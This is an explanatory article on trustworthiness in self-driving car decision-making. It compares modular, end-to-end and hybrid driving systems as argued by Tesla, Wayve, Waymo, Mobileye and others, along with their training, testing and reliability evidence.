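# Trustworthiness of learned decision-making in autonomous vehicles

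## How self-driving cars make decisions

A self-driving car, or autonomous vehicle, is a car in which a computer steers, brakes and accelerates in response to what its sensors detect. Some already carry paying passengers with nobody at the wheel. On 2 December 2026, Kothari reported in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had passed 200 million autonomous miles. Tesla announced the same day that its own robotaxis had passed 10 million, but did not make clear whether that total includes miles under human supervision.

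A self-driving car's driving policy is the software that decides, many times a second, which path to follow and how fast. For years it consisted largely of rules that engineers wrote by hand. Now it is mostly a large driving model, a neural network trained on very many hours of driving. Some developers expect more data and larger networks to make its choices reliable enough. Others think the network also needs explicit rules, a richer description of the scene and an accurate estimate of its own uncertainty. Much of the disagreement is about how the system should get from sensor data to steering commands.

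### Passing a double-parked van

A delivery van has stopped in its lane on a two-lane city street with its hazard lights on. A cyclist is approaching from the other direction, and the car behind the van must either wait or pull out across the centre line.

A modular system divides the driving task among separately built parts. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026), a survey from the University of Sydney, describes their usual order. Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) collect raw data, and a localisation layer compares the data with a map to fix the car's position. Perception turns the data into a list of objects, such as a stationary van and a bicycle 40 metres beyond it, approaching at 5 metres a second. Prediction extends each object's path a few seconds ahead. Planning picks a path and speed for the car, and control converts them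 into steering, throttle and braking. If passing the van takes six seconds and the bicycle will reach it in eight, the gap is two seconds, so a planner that requires a three-second margin makes the car wait. An engineer can later look up both times and the margin rule to see why the car waited.

The planner works only from that list, though. If perception classifies the van as a car queueing at a light, the planner will correctly follow its rules and wait behind it until the driver finishes the deliveries. Wang, Li and Zhao (2026), in *Recent Advances in Autonomous Driving Safety*, treat the way errors pass between modules as a main safety concern for modular designs. The other problem is the long tail, the many kinds of situation that are each very rare but together cause a large share of failures. Nebot and Berrio Perez point out that engineers can spend years adding rules for rare cases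 and never cover them all.

A pure end-to-end system uses one network to turn camera images (some designs add radar, lidar, sound or a map) into steering and acceleration, or into a path, and no separate component checks that path. Engineers train the network as a whole, so an error at the output adjusts every layer back to the raw pixels, and no layer has to label objects. The car pulls out around a stopped van because people in similar recorded scenes pulled out. Details that no engineer would have put on a list of objects, such as the van's driver walking back with an empty trolley, can affect the result. But if the car pulls out in front of a cyclist, there is no intermediate record to show whether the network failed to detect the bicycle or detected it and got its speed wrong.

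*Autonomous decisions* (Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz, 2024) traces the idea of a network that learns to steer to ALVINN, a 1989 project. In 2016, a network from the chipmaker NVIDIA learned to steer from camera images alone, though only in fairly simple highway driving. Nebot and Berrio Perez attribute the idea's revival to millions of hours of driving data from large fleets.

A hybrid system adds structure to the learned model. General Motors calls its version "compound AI". *Compound AI* (2026), by Agarwal, who directs the company's onboard autonomy work, describes the design. Shared network layers process all the sensor data. One branch then produces readable outputs, such as a map and the tracks of other road users. Another generates the car's path, using both those outputs and the network's richer internal signals. Guardrails then test the path against physics, the drivable space and safety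 margins. With the car behind the van, for example, the network might propose pulling out at once. A validation layer, which can reject a path before the car acts, would compare that path with the bicycle's track and reject it for leaving too little clearance. This works only if the system is tracking the bicycle. Because both branches in GM's design use the same shared layers, a single blind spot could mislead both the path generator and the check.

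Agarwal ranks compound AI above the other designs. In this account, modular systems need little data and are easy to inspect and validate, but they adapt poorly to new places. Pure end-to-end systems adapt well, but they need a lot of data and are hard to inspect and validate. Agarwal says that adding guardrails around an end-to-end network improves safety, but the network remains just as opaque and needs just as much data. The ranking is a developer's case for its own product, and Agarwal offers no measurements to support it.

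These designs overlap. Modular systems often use neural networks inside their modules. Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz, the chief executive and chief technology officer of the supplier Mobileye, describe a network with two outputs, one for control and one for a model of the surroundings, which still counts as end-to-end. For any particular car, knowing what an engineer can read out of the system and what can veto a path is more informative than knowing the company's name for the design.

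### Learning from people, then from simulation

Most large driving models go through two stages of training. The first is imitation learning. A fleet of cars records sensor data and the human drivers' actions, and training adjusts the network to minimize the average gap between its output and those actions. According to Nebot and Berrio Perez, the resulting model tends to drive like a good human, with natural lane positions and merges that other drivers expect.

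A system trained on recordings of human driving also inherits the gaps and habits in them. The recordings contain few examples of rare situations, which people handle inconsistently. Even in common situations, the examples can be bad. Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz cite Elon Musk's account of Tesla having to remove rolling stops from its training data because so many people creep through stop signs. Good drivers also seldom drift half a metre towards a parked van, so the recordings contain few examples of how to recover from doing so. A small error can therefore put the car in a position for which its training offers little guidance, and its next error is likely to be larger.

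The second stage, reinforcement learning, has a different goal. The model drives in a simulator, a formula scores the outcome, and training adjusts the network to raise the expected total score. Nebot and Berrio Perez list larger safety margins, smoother driving and fewer interventions as examples of what a developer might reward. The simulator can stage sudden cut-ins or unusual roadworks thousands of times, while collecting that many examples on real streets would be slow or dangerous.

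Choosing the score is difficult. Suppose the formula gives one point for each second saved and subtracts 1,000 for a collision. If passing the van saves a minute, passing raises the expected score whenever the chance of a collision is below 6 percent, a threshold that is far too high. Raising the penalty to 100 million lowers the threshold to 0.6 in a million, but the car may then never pass if the model cannot estimate so small a chance. Nebot and Berrio Perez name reward design, the realism of the simulation and computing power as the limits on this stage. They also argue that this stage is how a system can become safer than the people it copied. Their reasoning is sensible, since the training no longer aims at resemblance to humans, but it is based only on the training objective and needs to be confirmed by driving results.

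### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

Developers test the finished policy in two ways. The first, an open-loop test, compares the model's output with recorded human driving, and the output doesn't affect what happens in the recording. For example, if a recording shows a person driving past a van, the model receives the same sensor data, proposes a path, and is scored on how far that path lies from the person's. The test costs little, so developers can run it on a very large archive of recordings. However, the score can be misleadingly low or high. A model that would have waited safely behind the van scores badly, while one whose path is only 20 centimetres from the person's may score well even if it would clip the van's mirror.

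In a closed-loop test, the model's actions change what happens next. For example, a simulator may put the model in control of a car behind a van. If the car edges out, a simulated cyclist brakes or swerves, and the model must respond to the resulting scene. Small errors can therefore build up, as they would on a road. The test's accuracy depends on how realistically the simulated cyclist behaves. Driving on a test track or a public street is also closed-loop and avoids this problem, but it is slow and rare events seldom occur.

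### With and without a human supervisor

How well a policy must score depends on who catches its mistakes. The industry sorts vehicles into levels of automation, which NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, describes in its guide *Levels of Automation*. At Level 2, the system can steer and control speed continuously, but "you drive, you monitor". At Level 3, the system drives and a person must take over on request. At Level 4, "system drives, you ride", within a limited service area, and Level 5 removes that limit. Most of the argument concerns supervised operation at Level 2 and driverless operation at Level 4. A Level 4 car drives only within its operating domain, which is the set of roads, speeds, weather and hours it is designed for.

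Some invented numbers show how much the supervisor matters. If a system makes a dangerous error every 1,000 hours and the human catches 999 out of 1,000, an error gets through once in a million hours. Take the human away and one gets through every 1,000 hours, with the same software. (The catch rate is not a constant, either. People watch less closely when there is rarely anything to catch.)

The usual measure of reliability is mean time between failures, which Mobileye defines as the average time a system can operate without any failure. The figure depends on what counts as a failure. Mobileye's Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz count critical interventions, when a human has to step in. They say the target in Mobileye's dealings with carmakers is 10 million hours for a system that lets the driver look away. In May 2024 they put Tesla's supervised system, then at version 12.3.6, at roughly 10 hours.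 This estimate came from a competitor and used public data on software Tesla has long since replaced, so it can't be used to judge Tesla's cars today. But it does show how a company could sell a supervised system with about a millionth of the reliability that target requires.

Liability is another reason to require high reliability. In an interview in Transport Topics' *Mobileye CEO Shashua Expects Growth in Self-Driving Adoption*, Shashua argued that nobody can blame a driver for an accident after telling that driver it was fine to use a phone, so the required reliability should be "much higher than human statistics".

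### How often people crash

Those statistics are already hard to match. The mileage figures in the table are the distance Americans drove in 2024, about 3.29 trillion miles, divided by the crash counts in NHTSA's *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (2026). The hour figures assume an average speed of 31 miles an hour, which is implied by a driver survey from the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety (2025).

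| US crashes, 2024 | Number | Miles between crashes | Hours between crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| All police-reported | 6,180,241 | 533,000 | 17,000 |
| Injury, not fatal | 1,676,700 | 2.0 million | 64,000 |
| Fatal | 36,297 | 91 million | 2.9 million |

Someone who drove an hour a day would need about 8,000 years to accumulate 2.9 million hours. Tesla's 10 million robotaxi miles are about a ninth of the average distance between fatal crashes, so even a perfect record over that distance would be very weak evidence about the risk of death. The human average is also improving. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026) reports that the rate fell from 1.19 to 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles in a year. That average includes drunk drivers, who were involved in crashes that accounted for 30 percent of deaths in 2024. A fair benchmark for a robotaxi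 would have to account for both the falling rate and the mix of drivers.

Making failures very rare requires engineers to work through a long tail of rare situations, which could take years. In an example from Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz, a system averages a million hours between failures, which come from 1,000 different situations, each with a one-in-a-billion chance of occurring in any hour. To reach 10 million hours, engineers must fix 900 of them. A million cars driving an hour a day will meet about one a day, so they estimate that the work would take around three years. Their assumptions actually imply about 2,300 days, or a little over six years, even if every repair works and breaks nothing else. This is because each situation occurs once in 1,000 days on average, so new ones appear less often as engineers fix those already found. The real work could take more or less time, since, as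 they say, no one knows the structure of the tail.

### What "trustworthy" means in practice

A trustworthy system should first have a long average time between failures, but a car with an excellent average can still fail every time it meets one uncommon kind of junction. So the car should also behave predictably, doing much the same thing in similar situations. Testers can check this by changing details that should not affect its decisions, such as the colour of a nearby van, and seeing whether its path changes. Predictability also matters to other road users, such as cyclists, who have to guess what the car will do.

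Driving lawfully is a separate requirement from driving safely and smoothly. Rolling through a stop sign at an empty junction may be smooth, humanlike and harmless, but it is illegal. Getting past a double-parked van is more awkward where the centre line is solid, because someone has to decide in advance whether the car may cross it.

The car should also detect when it is outside its operating domain, for example because of fog, and respond by slowing or stopping somewhere safe. Its model's probabilities should be calibrated, meaning that when the model gives a 99 percent chance that the oncoming lane is clear, the lane is clear 99 times in 100.

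Last, someone other than the developer must be able to examine the evidence, and regulators have begun to write this into rules. In June 2026 a United Nations forum on vehicle standards adopted what UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) calls the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. According to the fuller version of the story, Global Issues' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), they require performance at least equal to that of a competent human driver, audited safety management, on-board data recording and continued reporting after the cars are deployed. The proposal behind the rules, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), also requires virtual, track and real-world testing and a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use.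 A mileage total that does not separate supervised from driverless miles would be weak evidence in a safety case.

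## The case for learning everything from data

Tesla and Wayve, a London company, hold that one network trained on enough well-chosen driving data will make better decisions than a system assembled from separate parts. Alex Kendall, Wayve's chief executive, co-founded the company in 2017 to replace hand-engineered perception, mapping, planning and control with a single learned model. In the Sequoia Capital interview *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*, Kendall recalls that others in the industry usually replied that nobody could make such a system safe or understand what it was doing.

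Tesla adopted the idea later. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads its AI team, says the company first built a modular system because it was much easier to debug. According to Nebot and Berrio Perez, Tesla replaced thousands of lines of hand-written code with one network in 2024, in version 12 of its driving software, Full Self-Driving. Elluswamy has explained the reasons for the change in three talks: *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future* (2025) and two titled *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla* (February and June 2026).

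### The puddle and the oncoming lane

All three talks include a clip of a Tesla approaching a large puddle on a two-way road. Suppose an engineer has written one rule against entering the oncoming lane and another to avoid puddles. The two rules conflict here, so the engineer needs a third to rank them. The right ranking depends on whether a car is coming and on how far ahead the cameras can see, since a car may be hidden around the next bend. In the clip, the cameras can see far ahead and the lane is clear, and the car goes around the puddle.

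Modular planners are usually less crude than this. Many add up penalties for discomfort, delay and risk, then choose the path with the lowest total. Elluswamy replies that nobody knows how to set the penalties. Even braking for an obstacle has no single correct answer, because braking late is uncomfortable, braking early is slow, and the best moment changes with speed and situation. In a post quoted in Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*, he calls such choices "mini-trolley problems", after the philosophers' puzzle about choosing between harms. He argues that cars meet them constantly and that a network trained on human driving will "learn values that are aligned with what humans value".

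The first half of this argument is hard to dispute, but the second is weaker because how people drive is an imperfect guide to what they value. Elluswamy told the June audience that some drivers "do horrible things for no good reason, maybe for fun". Someone at Tesla therefore has to decide which recordings the system should imitate, and that decision involves some of the value judgements that engineers used to write into the planner's code. The puddle example also shows only that a system should learn its trade-offs. A separate planning module could learn them too, so the case for putting perception and planning in the same network needs a further argument.

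### Chickens, geese and joint training

Elluswamy makes that argument with two more clips. In one, chickens are crossing a road, and the car waits for all of them, including a straggler. In the other, geese are standing in a puddle, and an empty car on its way to its owner backs up and drives around them. A perception module might describe the last chicken and the nearest goose identically, as a nearly stationary bird a few metres ahead, even though their posture and leg movement differ. Elluswamy said in February that to keep that information in a modular system, engineers would need something like "a chicken leg detector", plus a prediction module that could use its output.

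Elluswamy calls the boundaries between modules "leaky abstractions", meaning that details they were supposed to hide turn out to matter. Uncertainty is one such detail. A blurred shape might be a bag or a dog, but once the perception module labels it a bag, the planner gets no signal to slow down. He concedes that engineers can pass probabilities along with the labels, but doubts that this works well in practice.

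In an end-to-end system, the same information can influence steering even if no engineer has defined a category for it. Training also adjusts all the layers, including those that process camera images, to reduce errors in the final driving output. A perception module trained separately to minimise its average error in locating objects gains as much from placing a parked car behind the vehicle a metre more accurately as from doing so for an oncoming bicycle. Joint training prioritises improvements that affect the driving, to the extent that the training score measures good driving.

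According to Elluswamy, a single network does a fixed amount of computation for each decision, so engineers know how long it will take, whereas code with many branches can take longer in complicated scenes. He says retraining on old and new cases together should also reduce what he calls the "whack-a-mole problem", in which a fix in one place breaks something elsewhere, though developers still need good tests to catch the breakages.

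These are strong objections to narrow interfaces, such as a bare list of labelled objects. They are weaker against a design like General Motors' compound AI, where the path generator receives the network's internal signals as well as the readable outputs.

### The bitter lesson

A historical argument underlies the engineering ones. In 2019 the computer scientist Rich Sutton published *The Bitter Lesson*, a short essay on 70 years of AI research. Its central claim is that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective" (quoted in Rogers, 2026, *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*). In chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, researchers first built programs that used human experts' knowledge, but these were later outperformed by programs that relied more on search or learning and more on computing power.

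Elluswamy places Tesla on "the right side of the bitter lesson", betting on larger networks, more data and more training. George Hotz, founder of the driver-assistance company comma, takes a stricter position in his blog post *where the bitter lesson ends* (geohot, 2024). He argues that human DNA contains no reference to traffic cones because people learn about them from experience, so "there shouldn't be any reference to traffic cones in your codebase". Kendall extends the argument beyond driving, saying in Ingenia's *Wayve is scaling self-driving AI around the world* that learning to manipulate objects should make a network better at driving, and vice versa.

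Rogers distinguishes a hard reading of Sutton, that scale is all you need, from a soft one, that methods built on human knowledge have historically lost to methods built on computation. The soft reading fairly summarizes Sutton's examples. Extending it to driverless cars requires care, because chess and Go have exact rules, so a program can play millions of perfectly simulated games, and losing a game harms nobody. Kendall largely accepts the point about simulation. He cites AlphaGo, which beat the world's best Go players, as proof of what a perfect simulator makes possible, and says that anyone who had one for driving would already have solved driving.

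Raquel Urtasun runs Waabi, a Canadian developer of self-driving trucks and robotaxis. At a 2026 conference, according to the CEOInterviews.AI profile *Raquel Urtasun*, she argued that the approach used for large language models does not work for machines in the physical world, where developers must prove safety before deployment. A chatbot company can release a flawed model and fix it as complaints come in, which a developer of driverless trucks cannot do.

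### Two billion tokens in, two out

Tesla's network takes in video, sound, the car's speed and motion, and a map with a route. Elluswamy measures all this in tokens, the small chunks of data that a network handles as units. His post on the subject, which Wallstreetcn's *Tesla's AI Head Reveals for the First Time the Methodology Behind FSD* (2025) reproduces in translation, shows the calculation. Seven cameras each produce 36 frames a second, each frame has 5 million pixels, and one token covers a patch of 5 by 5 pixels. The network needs about 30 seconds of history, partly because a car at a four-way stop has to remember who arrived first. That comes to

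7 × 36 × 5,000,000 × 30 ÷ 25 ≈ 1.5 billion tokens.

An eighth camera, which some of the cars have, raises the total to 1.7 billion. Speed and sound readings add only a million or two, so Elluswamy's "roughly two billion" is rounded up considerably. The system outputs two tokens, the next steering command and the next acceleration command, 36 times a second. It must do this on the car's own computer with limited power. Elluswamy says that feeding everything into a giant standard network would be very difficult, but the talks do not explain how Tesla's production network is built to avoid the problem.

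He is more open about a second difficulty. With so much input, a network can find many spurious correlations, which are patterns that fit the recordings but have nothing to do with why people acted as they did. His example is a network that brakes because tree branches are shaking. If drivers in the training data often slowed down on windy days, that rule would score rather well. The network has to learn the actual cause instead, such as the turn signal on the car in front.

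Tesla's main remedy is varied data. Recordings in which branches shook and nobody braked will weaken the false rule. This should work for coincidences to which the fleet has recorded plenty of exceptions. It will help less where a cause almost always appears with something irrelevant, because the network cannot learn which of the two matters from another million hours of the same pattern.

The fleet can supply about 500 years of driving a day, or some 4.4 million hours, which is more than Tesla could store. Most of it is uneventful motorway. So Tesla identifies interesting moments first and collects only those. Elluswamy lists three ways of finding them:

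- explicit triggers that engineers define;
- small neural networks that look for particular scenes;
- comparisons between what the driving model predicted and what then happened.

A school bus or a crossing fire engine might qualify. The third method is the most general, because it can flag a situation that no engineer thought of. The first two show that Tesla's system still depends on human knowledge of driving, some of which engineers have moved from the driving code into decisions about what data to collect.

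Elluswamy's best evidence for the approach is a clip from a wet highway. A car ahead begins to slide, hits the barrier and bounces back towards the Tesla's lane. The Tesla starts braking before the other car reaches the barrier, while that car is still moving out of the Tesla's path, and brakes firmly, at around 4 metres per second squared. A system that only projected the other car's current direction would not have predicted a collision. He also says that Tesla's software drove in China without any Chinese training data, and shows it reversing along a mountain road to let an oncoming car pass.

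Wayve has no comparable fleet of its own. It pools recordings from dashcams, carmakers, commercial fleets and robot operators, then uses clustering to find unusual events and situations its model handles badly. Kendall says the company drove in more than 500 cities in one year, and was giving journalists rides in a Nissan in Tokyo four months after its first drive there. When Wayve expanded from Britain to the United States, the model needed hundreds of hours of local data to get within 10 percent of its best performance. It needed less for Germany. He reports that safety and smoothness carried over almost unchanged, but road signs, navigation and local driving customs were harder.

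The videos show that these networks can handle scenes nobody programmed them to handle. But Tesla selected the videos, so they don't show how often the networks fail, and Elluswamy told his June audience that he had shown "a lot of success cases". Wayve's figures compare its model with itself, so a model could transfer well to new places and still be far from the reliability that driverless operation needs. Measured scaling curves are needed to determine whether failures fall fast enough as data and models grow.

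### Readable outputs from a black box

Critics call end-to-end networks black boxes because nobody can point to the step that produced a bad decision. Elluswamy answers that a network that outputs steering can also output other information. Engineers can prompt Tesla's network for the positions of vehicles, the state of traffic lights, the edges of the road or an explanation in plain language. He says a smaller version of the language-reasoning model already runs in version 14 of the software.

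One of these outputs is a three-dimensional reconstruction of the surroundings, made with Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as a mass of soft coloured blobs that software can draw from any angle. The standard method produces poor images when the viewpoint moves far from the original camera positions. It can also take tens of minutes, while Tesla's version takes about 220 milliseconds. If a car parks too close to a white car beside it, an engineer can rotate the reconstruction to check whether the network put the white car in the wrong place. If it did, further training can target that error.

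This is useful for finding faults, and it means that calling the network simply a "black box" is out of date. But a correct reconstruction only shows that the information exists somewhere in the network. The part that produces the steering command may not have used it. If a car pulls out around a stopped van into the path of a cyclist, an engineer might find the bicycle reconstructed perfectly and still not know why the car pulled out. A better test would be to remove the bicycle in a simulation and see whether the steering changes. Elluswamy said in October 2025 that, in the car, "the only thing that actually matters" is the control action. In February he added that Tesla can attach the reasoning outputs during training and detach them on the road. His claim that these outputs help provide "guarantees" about rare situations is therefore too strong.

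Kendall argues instead that tools for examining networks have improved a great deal, and that it is "naive" to expect a complex intelligent machine to be interpretable down to a single line of code. Wayve's Lingo model can drive and answer questions about the risks it detects and what it predicts will happen next, and he imagines regulators questioning such a system directly. Its answers would need the same checking as Tesla's reconstructions, because a fluent explanation can misstate why the model acted as it did.

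At least one customer, Nissan, remains uneasy about Wayve's system, which it plans to sell in a van in Japan by March 2028. Nissan's technology chief, Eiichi Akashi, calls the system the "most advanced" but also "difficult to peer into", according to Claims Journal's *Wayve Courts Automakers With AI Driving System That Learns Like Humans* (2026).

### A simulator learned from the same recordings

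Elluswamy considers evaluation the hardest problem. A car can drive safely for a year and then have one failure that ends the programme. Elluswamy, whose company has perhaps the most recordings to score against, also concedes that a model trained on a large amount of human driving may have open-loop scores that "look amazing" and still drive badly.

Tesla's response is a second network that simulates the world. The driving network takes in video and produces an action. The simulator takes in past video and an action, and produces the next frames for all eight cameras. The same recordings can train both networks, and the simulator can learn from bad driving as well as good, because it only has to learn what follows from each action. Tesla can then test the driving network in a closed loop by feeding each network's output to the other.

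Engineers use the simulator to rerun old failures. In one case, an earlier version of the driving system passed too close to a person walking a dog at night, and the human driver intervened. In a simulated copy of the scene, the newer version gives them more room. Engineers can also alter an ordinary recording so that a neighbouring car suddenly cuts in. They can also use the simulator for reinforcement learning, with explicit checks for collisions.

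How far to trust the results depends on what the simulator gets wrong. When Elluswamy showed the dog-walker scene in February, he pointed out that a stop sign had vanished from the simulated version, but said it wasn't the important detail. He was probably right, but a missing stop sign would matter in another scene. He says the simulator and the driving network can be verified independently because the simulator has access to information that the network lacks, but they share a source of data. If the fleet has seldom recorded cars sliding on ice, the driving network may handle ice badly and the simulator may also depict it wrongly, so a dangerous policy could pass the test. Wayve has its own learned simulator, GAIA, and Kendall lists better measurement, including a simulator that closes the gap with reality, among the remaining research problems.

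### How much anyone leaves to scale

Elon Musk comes closest to the hard reading of the bitter lesson. Tesla North's *Tesla FSD v15* (2026) reports that in April 2026 he said version 15, a model about ten times larger, would far exceed human safety, even in complex situations with no supervision. But TeslaMagz reports that on an earnings call he also described the next version as a "complete overhaul of the software architecture", due in late 2026 or early 2027. If it turns out to be much safer, no one will be able to tell from that alone how much of the improvement came from size and how much from the new architecture.

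Kendall rejects relying on scale alone. He thinks that scaling up Wayve's current approach without limit would eventually produce a car that could drive anywhere, but that with unlimited data the model would be little more than a lookup table, and nobody could afford to build it. He also says a developer can't "just pump more data in and hope that hallucinations go away". He wants an architecture that is safe by design and still learns end to end. He favours adding radar and lidar to go beyond human-level driving, while Elluswamy considers those sensors unnecessary.

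Kendall opposes attaching a rule-based system to a learned one, which he says often gives "the worst of both worlds" or adds cost and complexity. Wayve's network instead produces a "safety map" of the developing situation and identifies safe paths through it. Vijay Badrinarayanan, Wayve's vice-president of AI, told Reuters that pre-programmed safety logic "becomes brittle" in situations its authors did not foresee, whereas people stay safe by becoming more cautious when they do not know what comes next. This is an attractive way to handle the long tail of rare situations, but it requires a network that can detect when it is uncertain.

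Tesla also has safeguards against hardware failure. Every car has two computer chips with separate power supplies. Each chip runs a copy of the network, and the two cross-check each other. If one fails, the other can take over. But two copies of the same network will tend to make the same mistake about a cyclist, and none of Elluswamy's three talks describes a validation layer that could reject an output both copies agree on.

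Tesla also uses people as a safeguard. In a February 2026 filing with California's regulator, discussed by dshr (2026), the company said that its service in the state used supervised cars with a licensed driver at the wheel, and that it employed remote operators for both the Bay Area and Austin. In Texas, it runs some cars with nobody inside. *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'* (Compton, 2026) reports the company's total for such driving as of July, which was less than the 533,000 miles Americans drive, on average, between police-reported crashes.

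Wayve's first public robotaxi service opened in London in September 2026, and Wayve (2026) describes it as supervised. It has a human driver partly for legal reasons. Popa (2026) writes in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* that the cars have private-hire licences, which require a human driver, and that Wayve has not used Britain's new permit route for driverless services. The driver's presence therefore does not prove that the system needs one, but the service cannot yet provide evidence that the system could drive without one.

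Waabi accepts end-to-end training but rejects opaque systems. Urtasun told Autonomous Vehicle International that neither the traditional stack nor an unverifiable "black box" was fit for commercial use. Waabi's *Redefining safety* describes the company's system as end-to-end trained and "fully interpretable", with backup layers in hardware and software and a fallback to the least risky manoeuvre after a fault. It offers no measurements to support the word "fully", and Waabi's trucks in Texas still carry safety drivers.

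So none of these developers argues for a large network without safeguards. They disagree about whether the safeguards should include a separate component that follows explicit rules and can overrule the network. Waymo, which also uses end-to-end AI, told Reuters that such models alone "aren't enough to guarantee safety at scale".

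## The case for learned models inside explicit structure

Waymo puts a large learned model inside a system that also keeps a readable description of the scene and checks each path before the car follows it. Mobileye, General Motors and NVIDIA build their own versions of this hybrid, and none of them wants to go back to a driving policy written entirely by hand. Waymo's early cars used separate models to detect pedestrians, track cars and tell when a light turned green. In Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*, published in August 2026, Srikanth Thirumalai, the company's vice-president of onboard software, calls that arrangement "modular spaghetti" and says fewer, larger models work better. The companies building hybrids want the network to do most of the driving, while engineers decide some of what it has to represent and some of what it must never do.

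### From sensors to an approved path

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* explains its design with the example of a vehicle on fire in the road ahead, with enough room to drive past. Two parts of the model process this scene at different speeds. The fast one, a sensor fusion encoder, combines camera, lidar and radar data over time. It produces a list of objects and their properties, along with embeddings, which are long strings of numbers in which the network has learned to encode useful information. The list might contain only a stationary vehicle, while the embeddings also include information about the smoke.

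The slower part is a vision-language model, which can interpret images and reason about them in words. Waymo trained it using Google's Gemini and then on its own driving data. It may recognise that driving past a fire is a bad idea and prompt the car to turn around or take another route. Thirumalai says such models are too slow for real-time control and have too little spatial awareness, so this one only supplies hints. A "world decoder" combines the outputs of both parts, predicts what other road users will do, draws a detailed map and generates paths for the car.

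Waymo trains all this end to end, as Tesla does, but keeps explicit objects and road elements available alongside the embeddings. With these, software can measure the gap between a proposed path and a listed cyclist. It can also detect simulated collisions automatically, which gives reinforcement learning a clear signal, and build a simulation from a compact list of objects before adding any images.

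Mobileye relies even more on that last advantage. According to Mobileye's *Prof. Amnon Shashua at CES 2026* (2026), its simulator places cars, buses and pedestrians on real road layouts without photorealistic images, and can generate billions of hours of driving overnight. This is a fast way to practise decisions, but the simulator gives the cameras no input, so it can't be used to find what they would miss.

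Waymo's full model is too big for a car's computer, so the company trains a large "teacher" and then a smaller "student" to reproduce what the teacher does, which is called distillation. Waymo says students trained this way gain much more from scale, but it gives no scaling curves to support this. A student could match its teacher closely on average and still lose some of what the teacher had learned about rare situations, such as burning cars.

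The last step, the validation layer, checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws. Waymo calls it a "hard backstop" against paths that break a limit or risk a collision. The limits are explicit, but the layer is partly learned. Waymo describes it as independent, yet the world decoder supplies some of the signals it uses to check paths. If the encoder misses a cyclist, the validation layer may miss the cyclist too, unless it also has its own perception, which Waymo does not specify.

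Waymo builds its driving model, its simulator and a "Critic" from the same underlying model. The Critic looks for bad driving in simulation and on the road. When it flags an event, Waymo generates a better response, trains the driving model on it and tests the result in simulation. Thirumalai says that without a good Critic, the driving model risks "grading its own homework". The Critic reduces that risk but doesn't remove it, because a flaw in the shared model could affect both the driving and the grading.

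Most of the recordings used in this loop now come from cars driving themselves. That should help with a weakness of imitation learning, because the recordings include the car's own small errors and what followed.

### Waymo's safety bar

Waymo says it also tried the simpler design. Thirumalai told Axios in August 2026 that pure end-to-end systems were "not able to meet our safety bar at the scale that we operate" (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*). The claim deserves some weight because Waymo has the most driverless experience of any company. But Waymo published no comparative data with the statement, and it appears to have published none by early December. Outsiders don't know how large the rejected systems were, what sensors they used, how they failed or how safe they needed to be. Axios also points out that the standards Waymo is asking the industry to adopt favour a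 company with its long head start.

Thirumalai's post cites Waymo's safety record as validation of its lessons. That record compares Waymo's cars with human drivers, so it can show that the whole system works well but not which parts are responsible. A car driven by a purely end-to-end model, with the same sensors, maps and cautious choice of streets, might have done worse or about as well.

Waymo's safety record also covers more than one design. Yoshida's *Has Waymo Gone End-to-End AI?* quotes Phil Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University, as saying that a Waymo car rebuilt around end-to-end AI would be "a completely different vehicle", and that anyone who said the old safety data carried over would be making "a really suspect claim". Waymo has not gone that far, but over the years it has replaced many small models with a few large ones, so its oldest miles are weaker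 evidence about its current software.

### Bias, variance and tractors

Mobileye has a theoretical argument for structure. A learned system's total error has two parts:

total error = approximation error (bias) + generalisation error (variance).

A planner that receives only a list of labelled objects can't react to a detail that the list leaves out. The resulting shortfall, called bias, remains however much data engineers give the planner. A network that receives every pixel can react to anything in the image, including shaking tree branches. With limited data, it will learn some patterns that hold only in its recordings, a problem called variance. More data reduces variance, so an end-to-end developer accepts high variance at first and tries to collect enough driving data to remove it. A hybrid developer accepts some bias in return for needing less data.

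Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz concede that a fixed description of the scene adds bias, but give reasons to think the added bias is tolerable. A network that has to fit on a car's computer can't represent everything either. They think Waymo's driverless service shows that an engineered system can have small enough bias to be safe. Engineers can also add a component that bypasses the object list, much as Waymo's embeddings do.

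A network needs less driving data if it also has to label every vehicle it sees, as their example of a tractor shows. Suppose a car has a tractor somewhere in view once in 100 hours, but directly in front of it only once in 10,000. Over 10,000 hours, a network that learns only from steering and speed gets one useful example, while one that also has to label vehicles gets about 100.

The argument goes back to *On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2016), which demonstrates cases where end-to-end training needs exponentially more examples than training through meaningful intermediate steps. The 2024 post generalizes this to say that each subsystem needs exponentially less data than a single large network. The paper's result is narrower, because it doesn't show that ordinary driving is one of those cases.

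The tractor example also supports only part of Mobileye's design. It is a good reason to make a network label vehicles during training, but a single end-to-end network can do that too. Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz suspect that Tesla's already does. They cite the surroundings shown on Tesla's dashboard display and its purchase of 2,000 lidars from the supplier Luminar, which they think provide accurate measurements to train against. This is a competitor's inference, but Elluswamy's account of a network that can output vehicle positions and road edges is consistent with it.

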